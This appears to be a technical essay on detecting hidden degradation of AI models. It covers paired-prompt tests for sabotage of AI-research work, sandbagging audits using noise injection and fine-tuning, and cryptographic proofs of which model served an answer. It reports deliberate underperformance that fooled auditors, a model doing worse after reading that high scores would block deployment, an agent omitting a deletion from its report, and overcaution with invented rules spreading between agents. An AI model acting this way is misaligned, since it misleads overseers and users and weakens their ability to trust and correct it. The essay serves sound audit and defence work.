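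An AI laboratory that suspects it gets worse help can test this by sending the same prompts from its own account and from an unrelated customer's, at the same times and with the same settings. One account of each kind isn't enough, because any two accounts may differ for harmless reasons, such as being on different servers. If four AI laboratories and four other companies take part, and all four laboratories get worse results than any of the other companies, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/70, or about 1.4%, because there are 70 ways to choose four accounts out of eight. With three of each, it would be 1/20, however many prompts each account sent.

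Both groups should send prompts about AI development as well as harmless ones. If the laboratories get worse help with everything, the trigger is probably the account alone. If they get worse help only with AI development, the trigger is probably the combination of account and topic.

### A test of the November claims

The accusations of November 2026 are specific enough to test. Astropulse, whose comparison of Claude with Gemini Neon spread widely, reported that Claude had frozen parts of his image model that he had told it not to freeze. He said it had also recalculated data at every training step when it should have calculated the data once and stored it. He thought that Claude wrote good code for small models and that the problems began when he scaled a project up.

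Edwin Arbus of Anthropic objected that Gemini had started from code that Claude had written, so this wasn't a strict side-by-side comparison. 新浪科技 reports that Anthropic then reran the comparison overnight and that Claude still came out slightly behind. Lower skill would produce the same result as sabotage. Anthropic has said that it held back Fable 5.2's progress in some AI research skills, and Breunig notes that the model scores below GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of AI development. A test for sabotage therefore has to vary the stated purpose while keeping the required skill the same.

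This is possible because language models run on transformers, a type of neural network that can learn from almost any sequence. An auditor could write a set of programming tasks for training a transformer and describe each in three ways:

- as part of a new language model meant to compete with those of the leading laboratories
- as a system for forecasting the weather from sensor readings
- as a system for predicting emergencies from intensive-care monitors.

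The file names and comments would change to fit the description, but the calculations and hidden tests would stay the same. The hospital version would show whether Claude is simply more careful when the stakes are high.

The auditor would run the tasks on Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Arbus said the training adjustment behind the announced limits applied only to Fable 5.2, and that both models sometimes show the excessive caution he blames for many of the complaints. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later worked at Anthropic, asked whether Anthropic had only shown the model less of the relevant data or had added a final training step to weaken it. He worried that such a step could teach the model to hide its abilities. If Fable 5.2 learned to do that, it should react more strongly than Opus 5.5 to the language-model description. A smaller set of runs on another company's model would show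 whether the reaction is specific to Claude.

To check Astropulse's theory, the auditor could describe half of the projects as small and half as needing thousands of chips, then run all the finished code at a small scale. She could also tell the model, in half of the projects, that a person will review its work. These details require no extra sessions if she assigns them to tasks at random and keeps them the same in all versions of a task.

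The main measure would be whether the code passes the hidden tests. Each task should also include a few explicit instructions, such as which parts of the model must not be frozen, so that a program can count how many Claude breaks. Graders would then check whether Claude disclosed each violation in its final report. This check matters because, according to the log extracts that Jake Kozloski released about his dating company, Claude drafted a reply in November that said every preference it had processed was in place but didn't mention one it had deleted. The auditor should record steps, time and cost separately and set a generous time limit. She should also log which model answered, because both Claude models openly hand some kernel work to Opus 5.

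With a flip rate of 15%, 240 tasks would be enough to detect a gap of seven points between two descriptions for one model. Showing that Fable 5.2's gap is seven points larger than Opus 5.5's takes about twice as many tasks, because the comparison combines the noise in both models' results. With 480 tasks, three descriptions and two Claude models, the test would need 2,880 sessions. The auditor should register the main comparison before she starts and keep the tasks private until she has finished.

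The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The announced training limit | Fable 5.2 does about as well as Opus 5.5 on the restricted skills, and the stated purpose makes no difference |
| Weakening triggered by AI research | Fable 5.2 fails more often under the language-model description, but not under the hospital one |
| Overcaution | Claude checks more and invents more rules under both the language-model and hospital descriptions |
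| Ordinary initiative | Unrequested changes are about as common under every description, and in other companies' models |

If the test found no gap in Fable 5.2, it would rule out a loss of more than about 3.5 percentage points on tasks like these. Long projects would remain uncertain, because the trouble Kozloski describes developed over five weeks as one agent's rule passed to others, and a single session can't reproduce that. If the test found a gap only under the language-model description, the accusers would be right that Claude does worse work on AI research. They would still not know whether Anthropic had built in the weakness or the model had acquired it by accident, as DeepSeek-R1 may have done.

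## What can be established without the model's weights?

Paired prompting works on closed models because one endpoint supplies both sets of answers. Other outside tests also compare an endpoint's output with a reference, such as its answers from last month or those of a trusted copy. What an auditor can establish therefore depends on what the endpoint returns and what she has to compare it with.

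Researchers often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they disagree on what grey-box means. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean having the serving logs, system prompts and configuration without the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean having log-probabilities, a limited view of the model's internal activity and permission to fine-tune. These two kinds of access help to answer quite different questions, so listing what an auditor has access to is clearer than calling it grey-box.

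### What each kind of access adds

From a model's text output alone, an auditor can tell whether an endpoint has changed, whether it has got worse at chosen tasks, and whether it performs worse when a task is framed one way rather than another. Log-probabilities make changes cheaper to detect, but they don't show whether a closed model is the one its developer describes. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens in March 2025, more than most of the open-weight hosts they listed. But outsiders could compare them only with earlier log-probabilities from OpenAI.

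Some tests that need only text from the endpoint still require the auditor to have a copy of the model's weights. The rank-based test and API-TAIL, for example, use that copy to score the endpoint's text, so they work for open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen but not for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Model Equality Testing needs only a second set of answers for comparison, so it also works on resellers of closed models.

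Provider logs can show which model answered a particular request, and with which system prompt and reasoning setting. They might have exposed the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic's servers had to pick out the requests to weaken. But a weakness that a developer trains into the weights may leave no log entry. Logs also don't make every fault obvious, as Anthropic's slow search for the reasoning bug in Claude Code showed.

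A company that builds a product on someone else's model has its own prompts and tool records, but usually not the developer's logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies access to logs, source code, and training details as "outside-the-box" access, and reports that developers decide whether to grant it to outsiders and currently grant very little.

The last two methods in the table bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Both require the provider to let someone alter the model.

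| Method | Access needed | Reference needed | What a positive result shows | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated quality tests | Text | The endpoint's earlier results on the same tasks | The endpoint now does worse on those tasks | Weakness present since launch |
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | The endpoint's earlier log-probabilities | The endpoint has changed | Limits on particular topics |
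| Nearly tied prompts | Text and control of the temperature | The endpoint's earlier answers | The endpoint has changed | Limits on particular topics |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Answers from a trusted copy or the developer's API | The two sources differ | 8-bit compression |
| Rank-based test | Text | A local copy of the weights | The endpoint doesn't match the copy | 8-bit compression |
| API-TAIL | Text | A local copy of the weights | Some answers probably came from another model or an unlisted configuration | Closely related substitutes |
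| Log-probability comparison | Log-probabilities | A local copy of the weights | The weights or the serving setup differ | Changes no larger than ordinary software differences |
| Paired prompting | Text | The endpoint's work under another framing | The endpoint does worse work for one topic, purpose or user | Weakness that affects every framing equally |
| Review of logs | The provider's records | The configuration the provider describes | The provider handled a request differently from its description | Weakness in the weights, and false or missing records |
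| Noise injection | Permission to alter the weights | The unaltered model's score | The model may be able to do better | Hidden abilities that noise doesn't release |
| Training on a correct example | Permission to train the model | The model's earlier score, and an honest model's gain | The model can do better after very little training | Work with no clearly correct example |

### References for a closed model

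An auditor of a closed model can compare its current answers with its earlier ones, with answers from the same model accessed another way, or with its answers to the same request framed differently. The first comparison can only go back to when the auditor began saving answers.

Customers may also be able to reach the same model through a reseller or a large cloud company. Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Claude. If two routes give different answers, at least one differs from what the customer expects, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions to compare relays with a reference endpoint, and it states that a failed audit shows only that the relay was inconsistent with that endpoint under the conditions tested.

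An endpoint could give steady results for a year, match a second route and work equally well under every framing even if its developer had held back the model's performance equally on all requests from the first day.

### A model held back from the start

The argument that outsiders can't detect this has three premises:

1. An outside test can use only what the service returns.
2. Nobody outside the company has a reference for what the model would return without the limit.
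3. A strong model with a uniform limit can return the same answers as an honest but weaker model.

If all three hold, no outside test can tell the held-back model from the weaker one. The rule for updating probabilities makes this exact:

P(held back | answers) / P(weaker | answers) = [P(answers | held back) / P(answers | weaker)] × [P(held back) / P(weaker)].

If a model with a hidden limit and a model that is simply weak would give the observed answers with equal probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answers don't change the odds. An auditor who gave a hidden limit a one-in-20 chance before testing should give it the same chance after a million answers. Although the answers can't reveal the cause of the weakness in this case, a customer can still measure that the model is bad at a task and buy another one.

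Users and auditors can test only what the service returns, but they can also learn about hidden limits from other sources. People learned of the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 from a document, and an employee or a leaked file could also reveal a limit.

A model that hides an ability may leave traces in its answers. If the limit is clumsy, for example, the model might explain an algorithm perfectly and then fail to write it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team trained some open-weight models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. In a practice round, one of the two underperforming models sometimes made obviously deliberate errors, and the auditors caught one of them from its test transcripts. In the main round, they found nothing suspicious in the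 transcripts of a model called Cedar, which had learned to answer like a smaller model. So a model's answers can resemble a weaker model's closely enough to defeat capable auditors, although not every attempt will succeed.

The argument also depends on the limit being uniform. If a developer weakens only some requests, the model's other answers provide a contrast, and the difficulty is to find the affected requests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly random testing can fail here. Suppose a trigger affects a share ε of an auditor's test prompts but a share δ of a customer's real requests, and reduces the success rate on those requests by L. After *m* test prompts, any method of estimating the customer's loss can have an average error of at least

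(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger affects one test prompt in 10,000 but 30% of the customer's requests, and lowers the success rate on those requests by 50 percentage points, the customer's overall success rate falls by 15 points. An auditor who sends 1,000 test prompts has about a 90% chance of never activating the trigger. The formula gives an average error of at least 3.4 points in the worst case, however she analyses the results.

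Srivastava also shows that an auditor with an internal detector of known accuracy can estimate the loss, and that the number of samples needed doesn't depend on how rare the trigger was in testing. But part of this auditor's advantage comes from being able to sample real requests, where the trigger is common. Customers who test an endpoint on their own past work can get that part of the advantage without seeing the weights.

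### Can someone supply the missing reference?

The easiest comparison to find is the same model served by another host, but it can help only if the cause of the degradation is outside the weights, for example in a system prompt that the other host doesn't use. If the cause is in the weights, as with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code, the degradation will be present on every host.

Published scores can help customers detect a hidden limit if the developer tested the model before adding it, because customers who ran the same tests would get lower scores. Before drawing any conclusion, they would have to match the developer's reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts. If the developer tested the model after adding the limit, the scores would agree.

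Auditors can also look for an odd pattern of strengths, such as excellent general programming but poor work on AI research. But that pattern could equally reflect what the developer chose to train on. Without Anthropic's announcement, for example, outsiders could not have told whether Claude Fable 5.2's low score on a benchmark of AI development was intended.

A trusted evaluator with access to an unrestricted version of the model could do much better, because she could use it as the missing reference. She could send the same tasks to both versions and compare their answers without having the weights. Charnock and colleagues list two kinds of model that developers could open to evaluators: checkpoints, which are versions saved during training, and "helpful-only" models, which haven't had the training that makes them refuse harmful requests.

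The degradation an evaluator can detect depends on which model she uses as a reference, as Anthropic's models show. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, it also says that more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback to another model, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos. An evaluator with access to both could test that claim. But she couldn't use Mythos 5.2 to measure the limit on AI research skills in Fable 5.2, because Anthropic applied the limit to both models. She would need a checkpoint from before the limit was applied.

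If Anthropic limited certain skills by leaving out training data, a stronger checkpoint may never have existed, and the model has no hidden ability to detect. In that case "held back" and "weaker" describe the same model, and the remaining question is whether Anthropic told its customers about the limits.

The evaluator also has to trust that the company gave her the version it promised, and she needs time to test it. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

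### Hunting for hidden ability with the weights

The auditors in the UK experiment had the weights of all five models in the main round. Two of the models underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The password let the organisers measure their real abilities. The other three models performed normally. The rules barred the auditors from working out which public model each of the five came from, because they could then have compared it with the original. Even with the weights, the auditors therefore had no original to compare against, which is also the main difficulty in auditing a closed model.

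After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They caught Oak, but they also accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, the other dishonest model, was the only one fit to deploy. They would have classified three models correctly by calling every model honest.

One of the models the auditors falsely accused, Yew, was a copy of a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to perform better, and put the chance that it was underperforming on purpose at 95%. The scoring rules encouraged them to sound confident, but an outsider could make the same mistake by distrusting a closed model because it falls short of expectations.

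Asking the models did not help either, because those that underperformed on purpose incriminated themselves no more often than the honest ones. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about such behaviour to several ordinary open-weight models. A large Llama model falsely confessed on three questions and a small one on six, while Gemma and two gpt-oss models did so on none.

Internal evidence was better but hard to trust. The auditors used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they missed Oak and also gave high readings for harmless habits, such as an honest model's frequent double negatives. Because of these false alarms, the auditors gave the probes little weight, although relying on them would have somewhat improved the verdicts.

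In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem and checked whether it improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved so much that they now identified it with 96% confidence. They also cleared one honest model but lowered their suspicion of Oak, and finished with two out of five right.

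The auditors ran out of time to train Oak, a model that scored lower without a password, on the hacking puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues did this afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The gain from training can therefore greatly overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Training also improved honest models, including one that gained ten points on difficult science questions and that the auditors continued to accuse of hiding ability.

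Training on a single example restored full performance in both underperforming models on every task where they held back. Training is therefore better at removing deliberate underperformance than at proving it existed. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that training may not be feasible for open-ended work, where perfect examples are hard to write, and that outside testers often lack the access they would need. Testers don't always need a copy of the weights, since some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API.

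The game can't provide reliable detection rates because it had only two underperforming models, both made from the same Llama model, and one team of auditors. A model that came to underperform by accident might also be easier or harder to catch than one trained to fool auditors.

### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, got much more encouraging results with a method that needs no correct examples. They added small random numbers to a model's weights, gradually increased their size, and retested the model at each step. This noise usually makes a model worse. But if something in the model is suppressing an ability, the noise may disrupt the suppression before it damages the ability, which would raise the score.

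The improvement ratio is the best score across five sets of random noise divided by the score without noise. For honest models, it averaged between 1.00 and 1.14, depending on the model and test. For underperforming models, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. A classifier that used only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models it had not seen in training.

In one experiment, Mistral Large, an open-weight model, came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. Nobody told it to do badly, but it solved only about 67% of 30 mathematics problems. Two of the versions with noise added solved all 30.

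Some of the high ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because many of the models had instructions to get most answers wrong. A model that scores 5% on four-option questions could reach a ratio of 5 if noise only made it guess at random, since guessing scores about 25%. An auditor should therefore check that the best score with noise is well above chance. A score of 5% would be suspicious even without a noise test, because it is far below chance.

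Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after their game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they were doing their best. The difference is probably real, with a p-value of 0.018, but the results overlap heavily. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen underperforming case would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen honest one only about two times in three, so an auditor couldn't safely accuse a provider on that evidence.

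John Schulman asked whether Anthropic left out data or trained Claude Fable 5.2 to do worse. Training access might help answer this. If training on a few correct examples made the model far better at other restricted research tasks, it probably had the ability already. A gain of ten points would mean little, since honest models gained as much in the UK game. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to recover hidden ability without training, by altering a model's internal activity. The method works as well as fine-tuning, but it requires an honest model as a reference, and finding one outside the laboratory remains an open problem.

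## How could a provider prove what it served?

To earn customers' trust, a provider could attach evidence to its answers instead of leaving customers to test the service from outside. The evidence would have to show which weights, system prompt, routing rule and reasoning budget produced each answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to save money that customers can't easily see, several of which leave the weights untouched: swapping or compressing the model, skipping some of its layers, dropping earlier parts of the conversation, changing the hidden prompt, lowering the reasoning effort, and replaying an old answer to a similar question.

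Three examples help compare the available methods. In the first, a host serves a 4-bit copy of a model it advertises as 16-bit. In the second, the host adds a hidden system prompt with an instruction to be brief. In the third, the host's servers add a steering vector whenever a classifier flags a request as being about AI development, which is one of the techniques Anthropic named for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

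### Committing to a model without revealing it

Before a provider can prove that an answer came from certain weights, it has to commit to those weights. It can do this by publishing their cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weight file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The provider therefore can't later claim that it meant different weights.

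The hash reveals practically nothing about billions of weights, but it can expose a short system prompt. If the prompt is likely to be one of a few thousand sentences, an outsider could hash them all and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it.

Providers usually hash a large model in pieces. They then hash the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains, which is the root of a Merkle tree. To prove that one piece belongs to the model, the provider reveals that piece and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, or 20 hashes for a model in a million pieces.

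With an open-weight model, anyone can compute the root from the developer's files and compare it with the host's. A closed model has no public files to compare, but if an evaluator has tested the model with a given root, customers can check that they are getting the same one. Customers also need evidence linking each answer to the root, because a provider could publish the right root and run another model.

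### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation makes this connection with a signature from the chip. The provider runs its software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that even the operating system can't read or alter. When the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement. The customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

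The random number stops the provider from reusing an old signature. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes attestation for the routers that pass requests between customers and models, and its signed document also includes the key for the customer's connection. Without that key, a provider could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

Language models need graphics chips as well as a processor, so the proof has to cover both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version combines a signed report from an Intel processor with one from the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the reports pass verification. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes another design, which hashes the weights once at startup and then signs a statement for each answer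 linking the model, the inputs, the system prompt and the output.

Attestation has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, since it checks whether two hashes match exactly. It also adds little overhead. Cai and colleagues expect it to slow the service less than zero-knowledge proofs would. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its own additions lengthened the attestation procedure by about 1%, which excludes any slowdown of the model itself.

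The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, its signing keys and its firmware, and assume that nobody with physical access has found a way to extract secrets from the machine. She also has to know what the measured software does, because, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* puts it, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". If the approved software contains a rule for weakening answers about AI development, the chip will still sign a correct hash of it. Somebody therefore has to read the source code, compile it and confirm that the result matches the signed measurement.

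Song adds that attestation of this kind depends on particular confidential-computing GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a practical obstacle for Anthropic, which runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said in remarks transcribed by Willison that each kind of chip needs its own software. Anthropic could offer an attested endpoint on one kind, but customers whose requests ran on the others would get no attestation.

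### Proving the calculation itself

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that the committed weights, applied to a given input, produce a given output. The customer can check the proof without having the weights, repeating the computation, or trusting a chip.

Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it, as an old test by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds demonstrates. Suppose a provider says that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

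A(Br) = Cr,

which takes only three million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime *p*, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. The provider must commit to C before it learns *r*, or it could arrange its errors so that they cancel out.

Proof systems for language models apply related ideas to every step of the calculation. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the numbers the checker sees so that they reveal nothing about the weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still described such proofs as infeasible for large models. In November, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which can prove that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters.

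*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 chip proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

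Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Song notes that this comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model processes existing text. Models process text several times faster than they generate it, so proving should take a considerably smaller multiple of the time needed to generate an answer. Proving every request would still take far too much GPU time, but a provider that proved one request in 1,000 would add less than 10% to its computing.

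FlashProve proves less than its headline figures might suggest. According to Solberg (2026), whose paper *Sable* describes a competing system, each proof by default covers one token, the most probable one after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts an answer short, the proof is still valid for the shorter answer. Its tests used windows of 1,024 tokens, which is very short for a programming assistant that reads whole files.

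Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes provable inference, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The company calls the work intermediate progress. The team verified the protocol's security with Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, but doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

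Sable covers more of the answer by proving every generated token, the random sampling and the point at which the model stopped. Solberg proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as calculating the same tokens. It is 135 megabytes and isn't zero-knowledge. Around 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so for now Sable suits only open-weight models.

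### The model that the proof describes

Both systems prove whole-number calculations, because ordinary model arithmetic rounds in ways that depend on the server's load. The provider has to convert its model into an integer version, which behaves slightly differently. Solberg's version of the Qwen model chose a different most probable token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Anthropic's version of Llama disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. These differences needn't make the answers much worse. On two newer Qwen models, Solberg's conversion scored within two percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

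They do create a problem for an honest provider that serves the ordinary version and proves the integer one, because the two will eventually produce different tokens and the provider won't be able to prove the answer it gave. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes proofs for models of up to 70 billion parameters, also warns that proving such a replay doesn't show that the original calculation took place.

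Serving the integer version to customers solves this, but it can be slower. Solberg built an integer server and compared it with a standard 8-bit server on the same GPU. With one user, the integer server generated text slightly faster. Including the time spent processing prompts, it delivered 213 tokens per second with 32 users, while the standard server delivered 366.

Song takes another approach and leaves the ordinary server alone. The provider records its intermediate results and commits to them, and the proof then covers a random sample of the steps, each within an agreed margin for rounding. If a share σ of the calculation is bad, *k* random checks miss it with probability

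(1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ at one half and 105 checks, a provider could try to cheat 2⁶⁴ times and still have almost no chance of success. Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix calculations, but has produced full proofs only for answers from small models. The proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Because the check relies on sampling, a provider using Song's default settings could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

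Other researchers have reduced the computing time much further by accepting weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all of its intermediate values and reveals a few that the checker chooses. On a small Llama model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the checking about 12, whereas zkLLM, an earlier zero-knowledge system, needed 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. Each lightweight proof shows the customer some of the model's weights, so a provider with secret weights would have to limit how many it issued. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report that their method adds just under 1% to the provider's computing time.

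### Why a verifier can't just run it again

A verifier who has the weights, the full prompt and the settings could in principle rerun a request and compare the answers. The comparison usually fails because batching effects make answers vary even at temperature zero. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. When one part is busy, other users' requests can affect where a token goes.

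Software that always adds numbers in the same order makes exact replay possible, but Thinking Machines Lab found that it runs more slowly. The verifier also needs the same kind of chip and the same software as the provider, so a company that serves a model on four families of chips would need a matching verifier for each.

Alternatively, a verifier can replay the answer and allow for small differences. She gives her copy of the model the prompt and the finished answer, and gets its probabilities at every position in one pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), this is three to five times as fast as generating the answer.

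### Comparing the model's internal activity

In several schemes, the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer. SVIP, a method from 2024, uses a small trained network to test whether this activity came from the model the provider named. TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and their positions, and the verifier compares them with those from her own copy of the model.

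Researchers disagree about TOPLOC's sensitivity. A survey of security for hosted models, *From Models to Services* (2026), says it detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization. But when they set thresholds for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens. The fingerprints therefore seem to contain enough information to detect quantization, which the single threshold failed to use.

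The fingerprint Activation-DiFR combines a model's internal values at random into a much shorter list. In its developers' tests, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed about 7 bytes per token to match TOPLOC at 32.

A fingerprint shows that the named model has processed the text, but another model could have written it. A provider could generate every answer with a cheaper model, then run the text through the named model to get a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this brings back the cost the provider wanted to avoid. That seems too strong, because models process existing text three to five times faster than they generate new text, so the provider could still save a good deal.

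### Fixing the randomness

DiFR's other method, Token-DiFR, closes this loophole by checking how the provider chose each token. Servers don't really pick tokens at random. They use a seed, a starting number from which a program generates a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. In the usual method, the server takes the model's score ℓᵢ for each token, adds a number gᵢ from the sequence multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

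zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

Suppose the temperature is 1, the model scores "red" at 5.0 and "old" at 4.6, and the seed adds 0.2 and 0.9 to those scores. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the server must pick "old". If the provider returns "red" instead, a verifier who knows the seed can judge how serious the discrepancy is from the gap of 0.3. Rounding might explain a gap of 0.01, but rarely one of 0.3. Without the seed, she would have to accept either word.

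She averages these gaps over many tokens. When both sides used the right configuration, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly and contributed nothing. Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, allowing a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Storing the model's working memory in 8 bits was harder to detect and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. They did not test 8-bit compression of the weights, which tests of text alone often miss.

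The seed also makes the test harder to fool. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until its tokens were as probable on average as the original's, a test based on that average did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

The method was less reliable when honest providers used different hardware. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, it couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 when some honest runs used older chips. One honest setup, which ran the model in different software, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that setup out of their main results, so their error rates apply only if the verifier has agreed to accept the provider's software.

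The provider must not be able to choose the seed after writing the answer, because it could then search for one that made a cheaper model's tokens look right. In Sable, the seed comes from a number the customer supplies. Temperature zero needs no seed, so anyone with the weights can already use Token-DiFR to check hosts of open models. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a few hosts of a small Llama model.

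### When the developer checks the hosts

Moonshot has published comparisons of the companies that host its open-weight Kimi models. It tested each host's copy of Kimi K2 against a reference version, comparing how often and how the two called tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some hosts' copies were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

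Tool calls are worth measuring because one misplaced bracket can make a call fail and stop an agent's work. Moonshot's check needs no help from the hosts, and it alerts those that have made an innocent mistake. But a low score doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, a faulty prompt template or different default settings. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the hosts it grades, and nobody grades Moonshot's own service in the same way.

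### Three kinds of degradation

None of these experiments included a steering vector that switches on for one topic, so the last column of this table is an inference from how the methods work.

| Evidence | 4-bit copy | Hidden system prompt | Steering on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hash of the weights | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Attested hash of the weights, prompts and all serving code | Detected | Detected unless the approved version includes it | Detected unless the approved version includes it |
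| Exact proof of the whole answer, as in Sable | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Song's sampled proof | Detected | Detected if it differs from the committed prompt | Probably missed |
| Replay with the weights, prompt and seed | Detected | Probably detected | Probably detected, but only in answers on that topic |
| Comparison of tool calls | Detected if the calls change | Detected if the calls change | Missed unless the test covers the topic |

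A proof about the weights alone detects only the 4-bit copy, because the weights are genuine in the other two cases. An attestation could also miss a model change stored in a separate file, such as the small set of extra weights from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, unless the hardware hashes that file too.

An exact proof of the whole answer catches all three if the customer can see the complete input. Running the committed weights on her question alone would give different tokens from those she received, so the provider couldn't produce a valid proof. But most providers want to keep their system prompt secret. They would then prove that the answer came from her question plus some hidden text, and she would have to know that this text was the approved one. FlashProve's default check could also easily miss mild steering, since a steered model still produces the usual token most of the time.

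Song's sampled proof has trouble detecting steering. Adding a vector at one layer leaves nearly all of the other arithmetic correct, so the share of incorrect calculation would probably be far below the 50% threshold. The first version of Song's system also leaves out external classifiers, so it can't show why a request was or wasn't treated as AI research.

The reasoning budget raises a similar difficulty, because a provider can commit to a setting but the customer usually can't see the reasoning she pays for. *From Models to Services* describes a system called CoIn, in which the provider builds a hash tree from fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The customer can then check how many hidden tokens there were, and a second test looks for filler unrelated to the question. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of fabricated reasoning. Neither test would detect a model that had learned to think less. Song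 also lists this case as outside the scope of a proof.

### Checking without publishing

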